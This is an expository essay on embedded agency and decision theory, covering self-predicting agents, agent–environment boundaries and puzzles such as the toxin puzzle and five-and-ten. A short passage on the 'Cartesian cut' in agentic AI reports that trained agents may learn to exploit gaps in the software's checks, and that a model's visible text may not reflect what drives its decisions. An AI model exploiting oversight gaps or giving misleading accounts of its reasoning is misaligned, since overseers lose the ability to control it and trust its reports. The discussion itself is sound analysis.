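In one of their examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Each cares only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical, but each starts with a credence $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, each thinks, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Cooperating is best once an agent's credence in a copy exceeds one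 half. (If a partner who isn't a copy is equally likely to make either move, the two then choose alike at least 75% of the time, which is the threshold for evidential agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma.)

Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the credence in a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

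Suppose 5% of policies always defect, and in each round half of the other policies that have not yet cooperated do so for the first time, so that $m_k=0.05+0.95\times2^{-k}$. If the agents begin with a credence of 10% that they are copies, they defect for four rounds. The four matching moves raise their credence to just above one half, and they cooperate from then on. If they begin with a credence below about 4.8%, they defect forever.

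Meulemans and colleagues expect the initial credence to be high. A prior that favours short descriptions gives more probability to a universe with two copies of one agent than to a universe with two different agents, because the description of the first universe has to specify the agent only once. They prove that such a prior always links an agent's own policy to its environment to some degree. Two particular agents may still be different, and a strong prior could make an agent too quick to conclude that an unfamiliar agent is similar to itself.

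The main convergence result extends the classic theorem about Bayesian prediction to the agent's own actions. If the prior gives the true universe a positive weight, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. In the classic theorem, the environment doesn't depend on the agent's prior, but here the prior helps determine the agent's policy, which is part of the true universe, so changing the prior changes what the agent has to predict. Meulemans and colleagues meet the positive-weight condition with reflective oracles, and also with their own construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses can include universes with inhabitants that use the same predictor.

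Meulemans and colleagues then ask how such agents end up playing against each other. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's beliefs correctly predict how the game goes, and its policy is the best one given those beliefs when it treats its own actions as evidence about the others' actions. The researchers prove that the agents' play eventually comes as close as we like to such an equilibrium, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. This holds when the game repeats forever, everyone sees every move, and all the agents know their own payoffs and meet the grain-of-truth condition.

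Agents' beliefs must fit the game only for the moves they actually make. Two unrelated agents could cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter, because all agents must evaluate untried moves using the same account of how their policies are related, such as the fact that they run the same program. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. The proof guarantees only the weaker, subjective version unless further conditions hold. In more general environments, an agent may also be wrongly convinced that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and so never find out otherwise.

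These agents follow a version of evidential decision theory that treats each single action as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues chose it because it allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and because it suits today's language models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effect of an intervention. They set functional decision theory aside as hard to formalise in their setting. These are reasons the theory is convenient, but they don't address cases like the termite letter, where an evidential agent pays for good news that its payment doesn't cause.

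An agent that predicts its own actions can account for the mushroom's effects, but only if it uses those predictions when it plans. One of the framework's agents ignores them and looks for the best policy for the whole future, so it values the mushroom at 21, as AIXI does. Another agent, the *one-step planner*, optimises only its next action and uses its self-model to predict its later actions. Once the self-model has learned what mushrooms do, the one-step planner expects ten random actions, values the mushroom at 11 and leaves it alone.

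These results depend on strong idealisations. The framework's agents have unlimited computing power and update their beliefs without error, so a mushroom can disturb their actions but not their learning. They must also give every possible action a nonzero probability, because an agent that is certain it won't do something can't calculate what doing it would be evidence for. The five-and-ten problem arises from this difficulty. The agents' histories still alternate strictly between actions and percepts, so the framework assumes a boundary between agent and environment without saying where in the physical world it lies.

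### Where can a boundary still be drawn?

One candidate is the *Markov blanket*, a term from Judea Pearl's work on probability that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have applied to living things. A set of variables $b$ is a blanket between an inside $x$ and an outside $y$ if

$$P(x,y\mid b)=P(x\mid b)\,P(y\mid b).$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, the state of the inside gives no further information about the outside. For an agent, the blanket would consist of its sensors and actuators. The equation behind the separation assumption has the same form, with the history and the current action as the blanket between the agent's mind and its next percept.

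This definition lets us measure how badly the boundary fails. Take the shop that charges eager households more than patient ones, and suppose that half the households are eager. If the shop's list is always right, tomorrow's price reveals one bit about a household's program that its past orders do not. If the list is right 90% of the time, the leak is about 0.53 bits. Treating the boundary as real is then an approximation, and its error depends on how much the leaked information matters.

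A blanket can also hold when the inward condition fails. A blow from an anvil has to pass through the computer's case, so a blanket of every particle in the case would still hold. But this blanket carries much more than percepts, and knowing that it exists doesn't tell the agent what might come through it. Even a complete surface can't rule out the shop's list, because a copy of the program elsewhere keeps the inside and the outside correlated. A blanket also doesn't show that there is an agent inside, since even a stone has a surface.

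The boundary between an agent and its environment can instead be a summary that discards detail. Someone across the room from a computer can see what is on its screen but not the voltage of each transistor, because noise along the way hides the fine detail. The computer's output is the information that still gets across the room, and its input is the information that reaches it from that distance. This explains why the dualistic model works so well for a chess program, and why it matters little whether we place a person's boundary at the eye or at the optic nerve, since both carry nearly the same information about distant things.

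This kind of boundary holds only for observers who can't recover the detail. Suppose a secret key changes a chip's power consumption by a hundredth of the noise in a single measurement. One measurement reveals almost nothing, but averaging 90,000 of them divides the random noise by 300, the square root of 90,000. The noise is then a third of the signal, and someone may be able to read the key. The boundary can also fail when nobody is trying to recover the detail, if a small internal fault has large effects, as when a single wrong bit in memory makes a robot turn left instead of right.

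Engineers sometimes build a boundary on purpose. Most AI agents today consist of a language model and ordinary software that runs it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between the two a "Cartesian cut". The model produces text, such as a plan or a request to use a tool. The software determines which requests to carry out, when to retry or stop, and what to store in memory, and it sends information about all this back to the model as text. Because the two exchange only text, engineers can log and restrict what passes between them and test the software separately.

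The channel also limits the model, which can't use information that the software doesn't put into words. Small changes in wording or format can greatly alter the model's behaviour. A model may therefore look less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. The experiments with hidden hints showed that the text in the channel doesn't always reflect what drives the model's decisions.

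This cut also divides what we would usually call the mind. An agent's notes may be in a file that the software shortens or another program edits. If the agent is the model alone, the edited notes are just a percept. If the agent is the model and its memory together, the edit changes the agent's mind directly, and the inward condition fails.

Training can weaken the cut even if the text format stays the same. When developers reward a model for the outcome of a long task with tools, it may learn to decide when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes, decisions that the software used to control. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that strong training of this kind can also teach agents to exploit gaps in the software's checks. Removing the model's tools wouldn't fully restore the cut, because a system that only gives advice can still affect the world through the people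 who follow that advice.

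## Can a world that reads minds make rational action impossible?

Someone who can read an agent's mind can reward or punish it for anything they find there, including its way of making decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists have used this to build cases where every choice seems to be a mistake, or where the agent seems unable to reason about its choice at all. Such a case would be worse than Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about which choice is rational, because there might be no rational choice at all.

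### Penalties for a way of deciding

No decision procedure does at least as well as all the others in every world. For any procedure D, whether it is causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or something nobody has thought of yet, we can describe an inspector who reads each agent's program and gives $100 to every agent that doesn't run D. An agent that runs D gets nothing, whatever it does.

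But no procedure could do best in every world, even if nobody read any minds. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in one world and the right door in another, and the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Whichever door its procedure picks, the other choice would do better in one of the worlds. The separation assumption holds in both. Nobody concludes from this that rational choice is impossible, because we expect a rational agent only to do the best it can with what it knows.

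The inspector does make a difference, since D gets nothing even if it knows everything about the inspection. But D makes no mistake, because it would get the same whatever it did. It is unlucky, like a short man in a country that gives money to tall people.

If the agent hears about the inspection in advance and can rewrite its own program, replacing D is an ordinary action that earns $100, so D itself will normally recommend it. Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if it tells people to stop believing it, and he argued that such a theory can still be true. The inspection therefore means that no procedure is best everywhere, but every agent can still choose rationally among the actions it has.

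### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that no decision theory does best on every problem. They claim only that theirs seems to do at least as well as its rivals on *fair* problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to whether the agent takes one box, not to its reasons. The inspector's test is unfair because its outcome doesn't depend on what the agent does.

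Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet make the definition precise. Suppose I have a copy of an agent, Fiona, and I punish anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the game is plainly rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare Fiona's result with how Carl, a causal agent, does when I punish anyone who acts like Carl. But they know of no general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one agent into a matching problem for another.

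The word "depends" causes more trouble because each theory can read it differently. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that evidential decision theorists can say an outcome depends on an action whenever the action is evidence about it, and by that standard evidential agents often do best. Causal decision theorists can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because its outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that functional decision theory does best only on a reading "tailored to FDT". MacAskill (2019) makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Each theory does best by its own definition of expected utility, so counting wins in the disputed cases assumes what the count is meant to prove.

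Schwarz also describes a case where functional agents seem to do worse than causal agents. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A causal agent in his position has no children and a happier life.

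A 2026 forum post, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, gives a reason for setting unfair problems aside without relying on the meaning of "depends". For every world that pays $1 million only to causal agents, there is a mirror-image world that pays $1 million only to functional agents. If we weight the two worlds equally, they cancel out. The same argument applies to deception. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor simulates the agent in an ordinary Newcomb's problem and pays the real agent $1 million if the simulation takes *both* boxes. A functional agent ends up with $1,000 and a causal agent with $1,001,000. In the mirror-image problem the amounts are swapped, so each agent averages $501,000 across the two problems.

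The cancellation depends on the equal weights. If the first problem has a probability of 60%, the functional agent averages $401,000 and the causal agent $601,000. An agent that knows the people around it dislike functional decision theorists has no reason to weight the two worlds equally. So fairness may help philosophers compare theories in general, but it doesn't determine which theory would serve a particular agent best.

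Demski suggests a more precise standard in a comment on MacAskill's critique. We first describe how agents come to face the problem and assign a probability to each way things could go, then ask which policy has the highest expected utility before the agent learns anything. *Updateless decision theory*, a relative of functional decision theory, follows this policy. The standard doesn't require a list of fair problems, but a causal decision theorist can still ask why an agent should judge its present action by what it expected before it knew its situation.

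### Agents that defy predictions

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if the laws of nature fix everything people do. Imagine a man who wants only to prove a predictor wrong. If the predictor tells him that he will turn left, he turns right. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the man could have the same data and computing power as the predictor, work out the prediction himself, and do the opposite. If Scriven is right, a problem with a perfect predictor and a well-informed agent may contradict itself, in which case it makes no sense to ask what the agent should do.

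In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the flaw in Scriven's argument, which assumed that the predictor and the man could both have enough time for their calculations. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose, for simplicity, that each must take at least one more step than the other. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict a man who takes 1,000, but a man with 1,002 steps can outwit that predictor. They can't both have enough time, because each would have to take more steps than the other.

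If the man sees the prediction, it cannot be correct, just as no credence can be correct in a sentence that is true only when one doubts it. This limits the predictor but not the man, because he wants to defy the prediction and succeeds.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem are contradictory for the same reason. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and an agent takes both if the second box is full but only the second if it is empty. No predictor can fill the second box exactly when this agent will take only that box. The usual version avoids the contradiction by basing the prediction only on what the agent would do if it saw the second box full.

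An agent can end up with less money because it has more computing power than the predictor. In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a problem now called *agent simulates predictor*. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The agent runs the simulation, learns what is in the opaque box, and treats the contents as settled, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation because it knows how such agents reason. It therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have got $1 million.

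There is still a best policy, which is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. The agent has trouble finding it because, by the time it knows what the predictor did, it no longer sees the prediction as connected to its choice. It would have to recognise in advance which of its calculations to leave out of the decision, and neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives it a way to do this. Under functional decision theory, the agent should treat the prediction as depending on its choice, but the theory has no full account of when one calculation depends on another.

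### Payment for an intention

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the *toxin puzzle* in 1983. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give you a separate reason to drink.

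A day's illness is worth enduring for $1 million. But you can foresee tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Kavka argued that you therefore can't intend to drink it, however much you would like to have the intention, because people form intentions for reasons to do the thing they intend, and the money rewards only the intention.

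Whether you have a best policy depends on what you can settle tonight. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and the billionaire pays $1 million multiplied by the probability $p$ that you will drink. Your expected gain is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p-10{,}000\,p=990{,}000\,p,$$

so the best policy is to drink for certain. It isn't ratifiable, because not drinking would save you $10,000 once you had been paid. If you can adopt a policy and stick to it, you should adopt this one. If you will reconsider tomorrow whatever you do tonight, the policy isn't open to you.

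Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, suggests that something is an option only if a decision the agent can make would bring it about. In one of his examples, you get a reward for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. Say each is worth $100. You sensibly decide to keep your eyes open, so if they close, it will almost certainly be by accident. If 99% of closings are accidental, closing your eyes has an expected value of $98. But if you decide to close them, you do it intentionally and lose $100, so the $98 is the expected value of an event you can't choose. If people can't form intentions at will, Kavka's million is also a prize for something they can't choose, and missing it doesn't make them irrational.

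Gauthier argued that you can form the intention and should carry it out, since a person who does both is better off than one who gets no money. Schelling and Parfit separated the question of whether to acquire a disposition from the question of whether to act on it. In Schelling's robbery, taking the drug is rational because it makes threats useless, even though the man then acts irrationally. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. MacAskill dislikes the phrase because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both. He would use expected utility to judge each separately.

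Schwarz adds that an agent can often get the same benefit by having different desires. A proud man may prefer public disgrace to paying a blackmailer. Refusing to pay is then rational for him, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

Functional decision theorists claim that an agent can get the benefit without changing its desires. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a computer program from publishing a secret. Publication would cost the victim $1 million. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose people who would pay always receive the demand, and people who would refuse receive it by mistake 0.09% of the time. Payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $900 on average, so an agent that follows functional decision theory refuses even after receiving the demand. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because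 the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes, called *Bomb*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted left, she would have left that box empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from what you do.

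If you value your life at $10 million, a policy of always taking the left box has an expected cost of $10^{-17}$ dollars, and a policy of always taking the right one costs $100. Functional decision theory therefore recommends the left box, even if you can see the bomb in it. MacAskill objects that if you know for certain what each option leads to, you should take the better one. Demski replies that we can't evaluate the choice without considering how people come to face it, and almost nobody who would take the left box ever sees a bomb there.

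In Bomb, the best policy and the best act are both easy to identify, but they conflict. I would rather have been someone who takes the left box, but now that I can see the bomb, I would rather take the right one. A theory has to determine which of these preferences should guide the choice, but the agent has a rational option under either.

### Reasoning about a choice one can foresee

An agent that can predict its own choice may reason incorrectly about the alternatives, as the *five-and-ten problem* shows. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code, tries to prove what it would get for each choice, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. One statement it might try to prove is "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

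In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the program takes the $5, it doesn't take the $10, so the whole statement is true. The program will take the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement, so a proof would make the statement true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two DupocBots cooperate, the statement therefore has a proof. If the program finds that proof first, it takes the $5.

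One remedy is a rule that the program must take any action it can prove it won't take. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10, so no such proof can exist in a system that proves only truths. This works for an idealised program that can check whether a proof of any length exists.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an evidential agent called Eve who can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. She can't work out what to expect if she takes $100, because calculating a conditional probability normally involves dividing by the probability of the condition, which here is zero. They conclude that she takes the $1. Schwarz doesn't see why she would, since many philosophers allow conditional probabilities in such cases, and even if the value of taking $100 were undefined, that wouldn't make it less than $1.

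Yudkowsky and Soares have a second version in which nothing is undefined. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits Eve's brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes $1, she takes $100 only when a ray has hit her, so taking $100 is evidence that she is about to have a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, and her beliefs are accurate.

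Eve is stuck at a bad fixed point. If she expected to take the $100, she would take it, and that expectation would be accurate too. A little experimenting is enough to get her out. Suppose rays hit her once in a million decisions, and she deliberately takes $100 once in 100,000. Rays then cause only about 9% of the cases in which she takes $100, so she expects to pay about $91 for check-ups and keep $9, which is better than $1. Causal and functional agents never have this problem, because they ignore the correlation between taking the money and being hit.

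Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a more general impossibility result. He divides an agent into Emma, who forms its beliefs, and Dan, who makes its decisions. Emma uses only the laws of probability. She prefers the action with the higher expected reward, conditional on Dan taking it. She is never certain what Dan will do, so all these conditional expectations are well defined.

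Dan must take one of $n$ boxes. Emma is certain that a predictor called Omega knows her data and her prior, so Omega can calculate her credence that Dan will take each box. Her credences add up to 1, so at least one of them is no higher than $1/n$. Omega puts a prize worth 1 in the first such box and nothing in the others. Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows where the prize is and that any other choice is bad. But her credence that Dan will take the right box is at most $1/n$, so she must expect a bad decision with probability at least $1-1/n$, which is 90% with ten boxes.

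Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the action with the highest conditional expected reward. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because under its framework's separation assumption, rewards can't depend, as Omega's do, on the probability AIXI assigned to the action it took.

The theorem doesn't rule out a best policy. If Emma's credences match the probabilities with which Dan chooses among $n$ boxes, his chance of winning is at most $1/n$, which he reaches by choosing every box with equal probability. The result also concerns what Emma *expects*, because Omega reads her credences and not Dan's program. If she gives every box an equal chance, the prize is in the first box, and Dan will win every time if he in fact always takes that box.

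Hoang's agents can also reason well about some predictors. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor calculates a probability that Alice will take one box, and puts $1 million in the opaque box with that probability. If the predictor has only the data that Alice has, she learns nothing new about its calculation from her choice, so she should take both boxes. But suppose she is 50% sure that she will take one box, and thinks extra data have led the predictor to a probability of either 45% or 55%, with equal chances. The opaque box is then full with probability 50.5% if she takes one box and 49.5% if she takes both. That difference is worth $10,000, ten times what is in the transparent box, so she should take only the opaque box.

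### When does a best policy survive?

If an agent has finitely many policies and each has a definite expected reward, at least one policy must be best, however closely the world reads the agent's mind. The best policy may still be a poor one. In Death in Damascus, for example, if Death can foresee even the results of the agent's mental coin tosses, every policy ends in death.

Soares and Levinstein add a merchant who sells a truly random coin that Death can't predict. The coin costs $1 and gives the agent an even chance of survival. If the agent values its life at $1,000, buying the coin is worth $499, while going to either city without it is worth nothing, so buying is clearly the best choice. But an agent that follows causal decision theory treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it always values one of the cities at $500 or more and refuses the coin.

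Once agents can randomise, they have infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one. A best policy exists if the expected reward changes continuously with the policy. One can also exist when the reward jumps, as long as the policy at the jump gets the higher reward. In the earlier example, the predictor filled the opaque box only if the agent took one box with a probability *above* one half, so the agent had no best policy. If the predictor also fills the box at exactly one half, then taking one box with probability one half is the best policy, and it earns 12.5.

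In the simplest case with no best policy, an agent presses a button with probability $p$ and receives

$$R(p)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } p=1.\end{cases}$$

A policy of pressing with probability 0.9 earns 0.9, but pressing with probability 0.95 earns more. For any $p$ below 1, the policy halfway between $p$ and 1 is better, but pressing with certainty earns nothing. There is therefore no best policy, so more information or computing power wouldn't help.

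Yet the agent can do almost as well as possible. If it presses the button with probability 0.999, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.001. Whenever rewards have an upper limit, we can choose any margin, however small, and some policy will be one that no other beats by more than that. No policy is the very best, but it would be odd to call an agent irrational for settling on 0.999. Without an upper limit, there may be no such nearly optimal policy, even when nothing reads the agent's mind. If someone offers you as many dollars as the number you name, you could always have named a number that paid any amount more.

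The jump is also hard to produce in practice. Suppose an inspector can't read $p$ directly, so she runs the agent's program 1,000 times and withholds the reward if it presses the button every time. The expected reward is now $p(1-p^{1000})$, which has no jump. The best policy is to press with probability about 0.993, which earns about 0.992. An inspector who reads $p$ from the program's memory can keep the jump, but a computer can store only finitely many values of $p$. In the usual 64-bit format, the largest value below 1 is $1-2^{-53}$, and pressing with that probability is the best policy.
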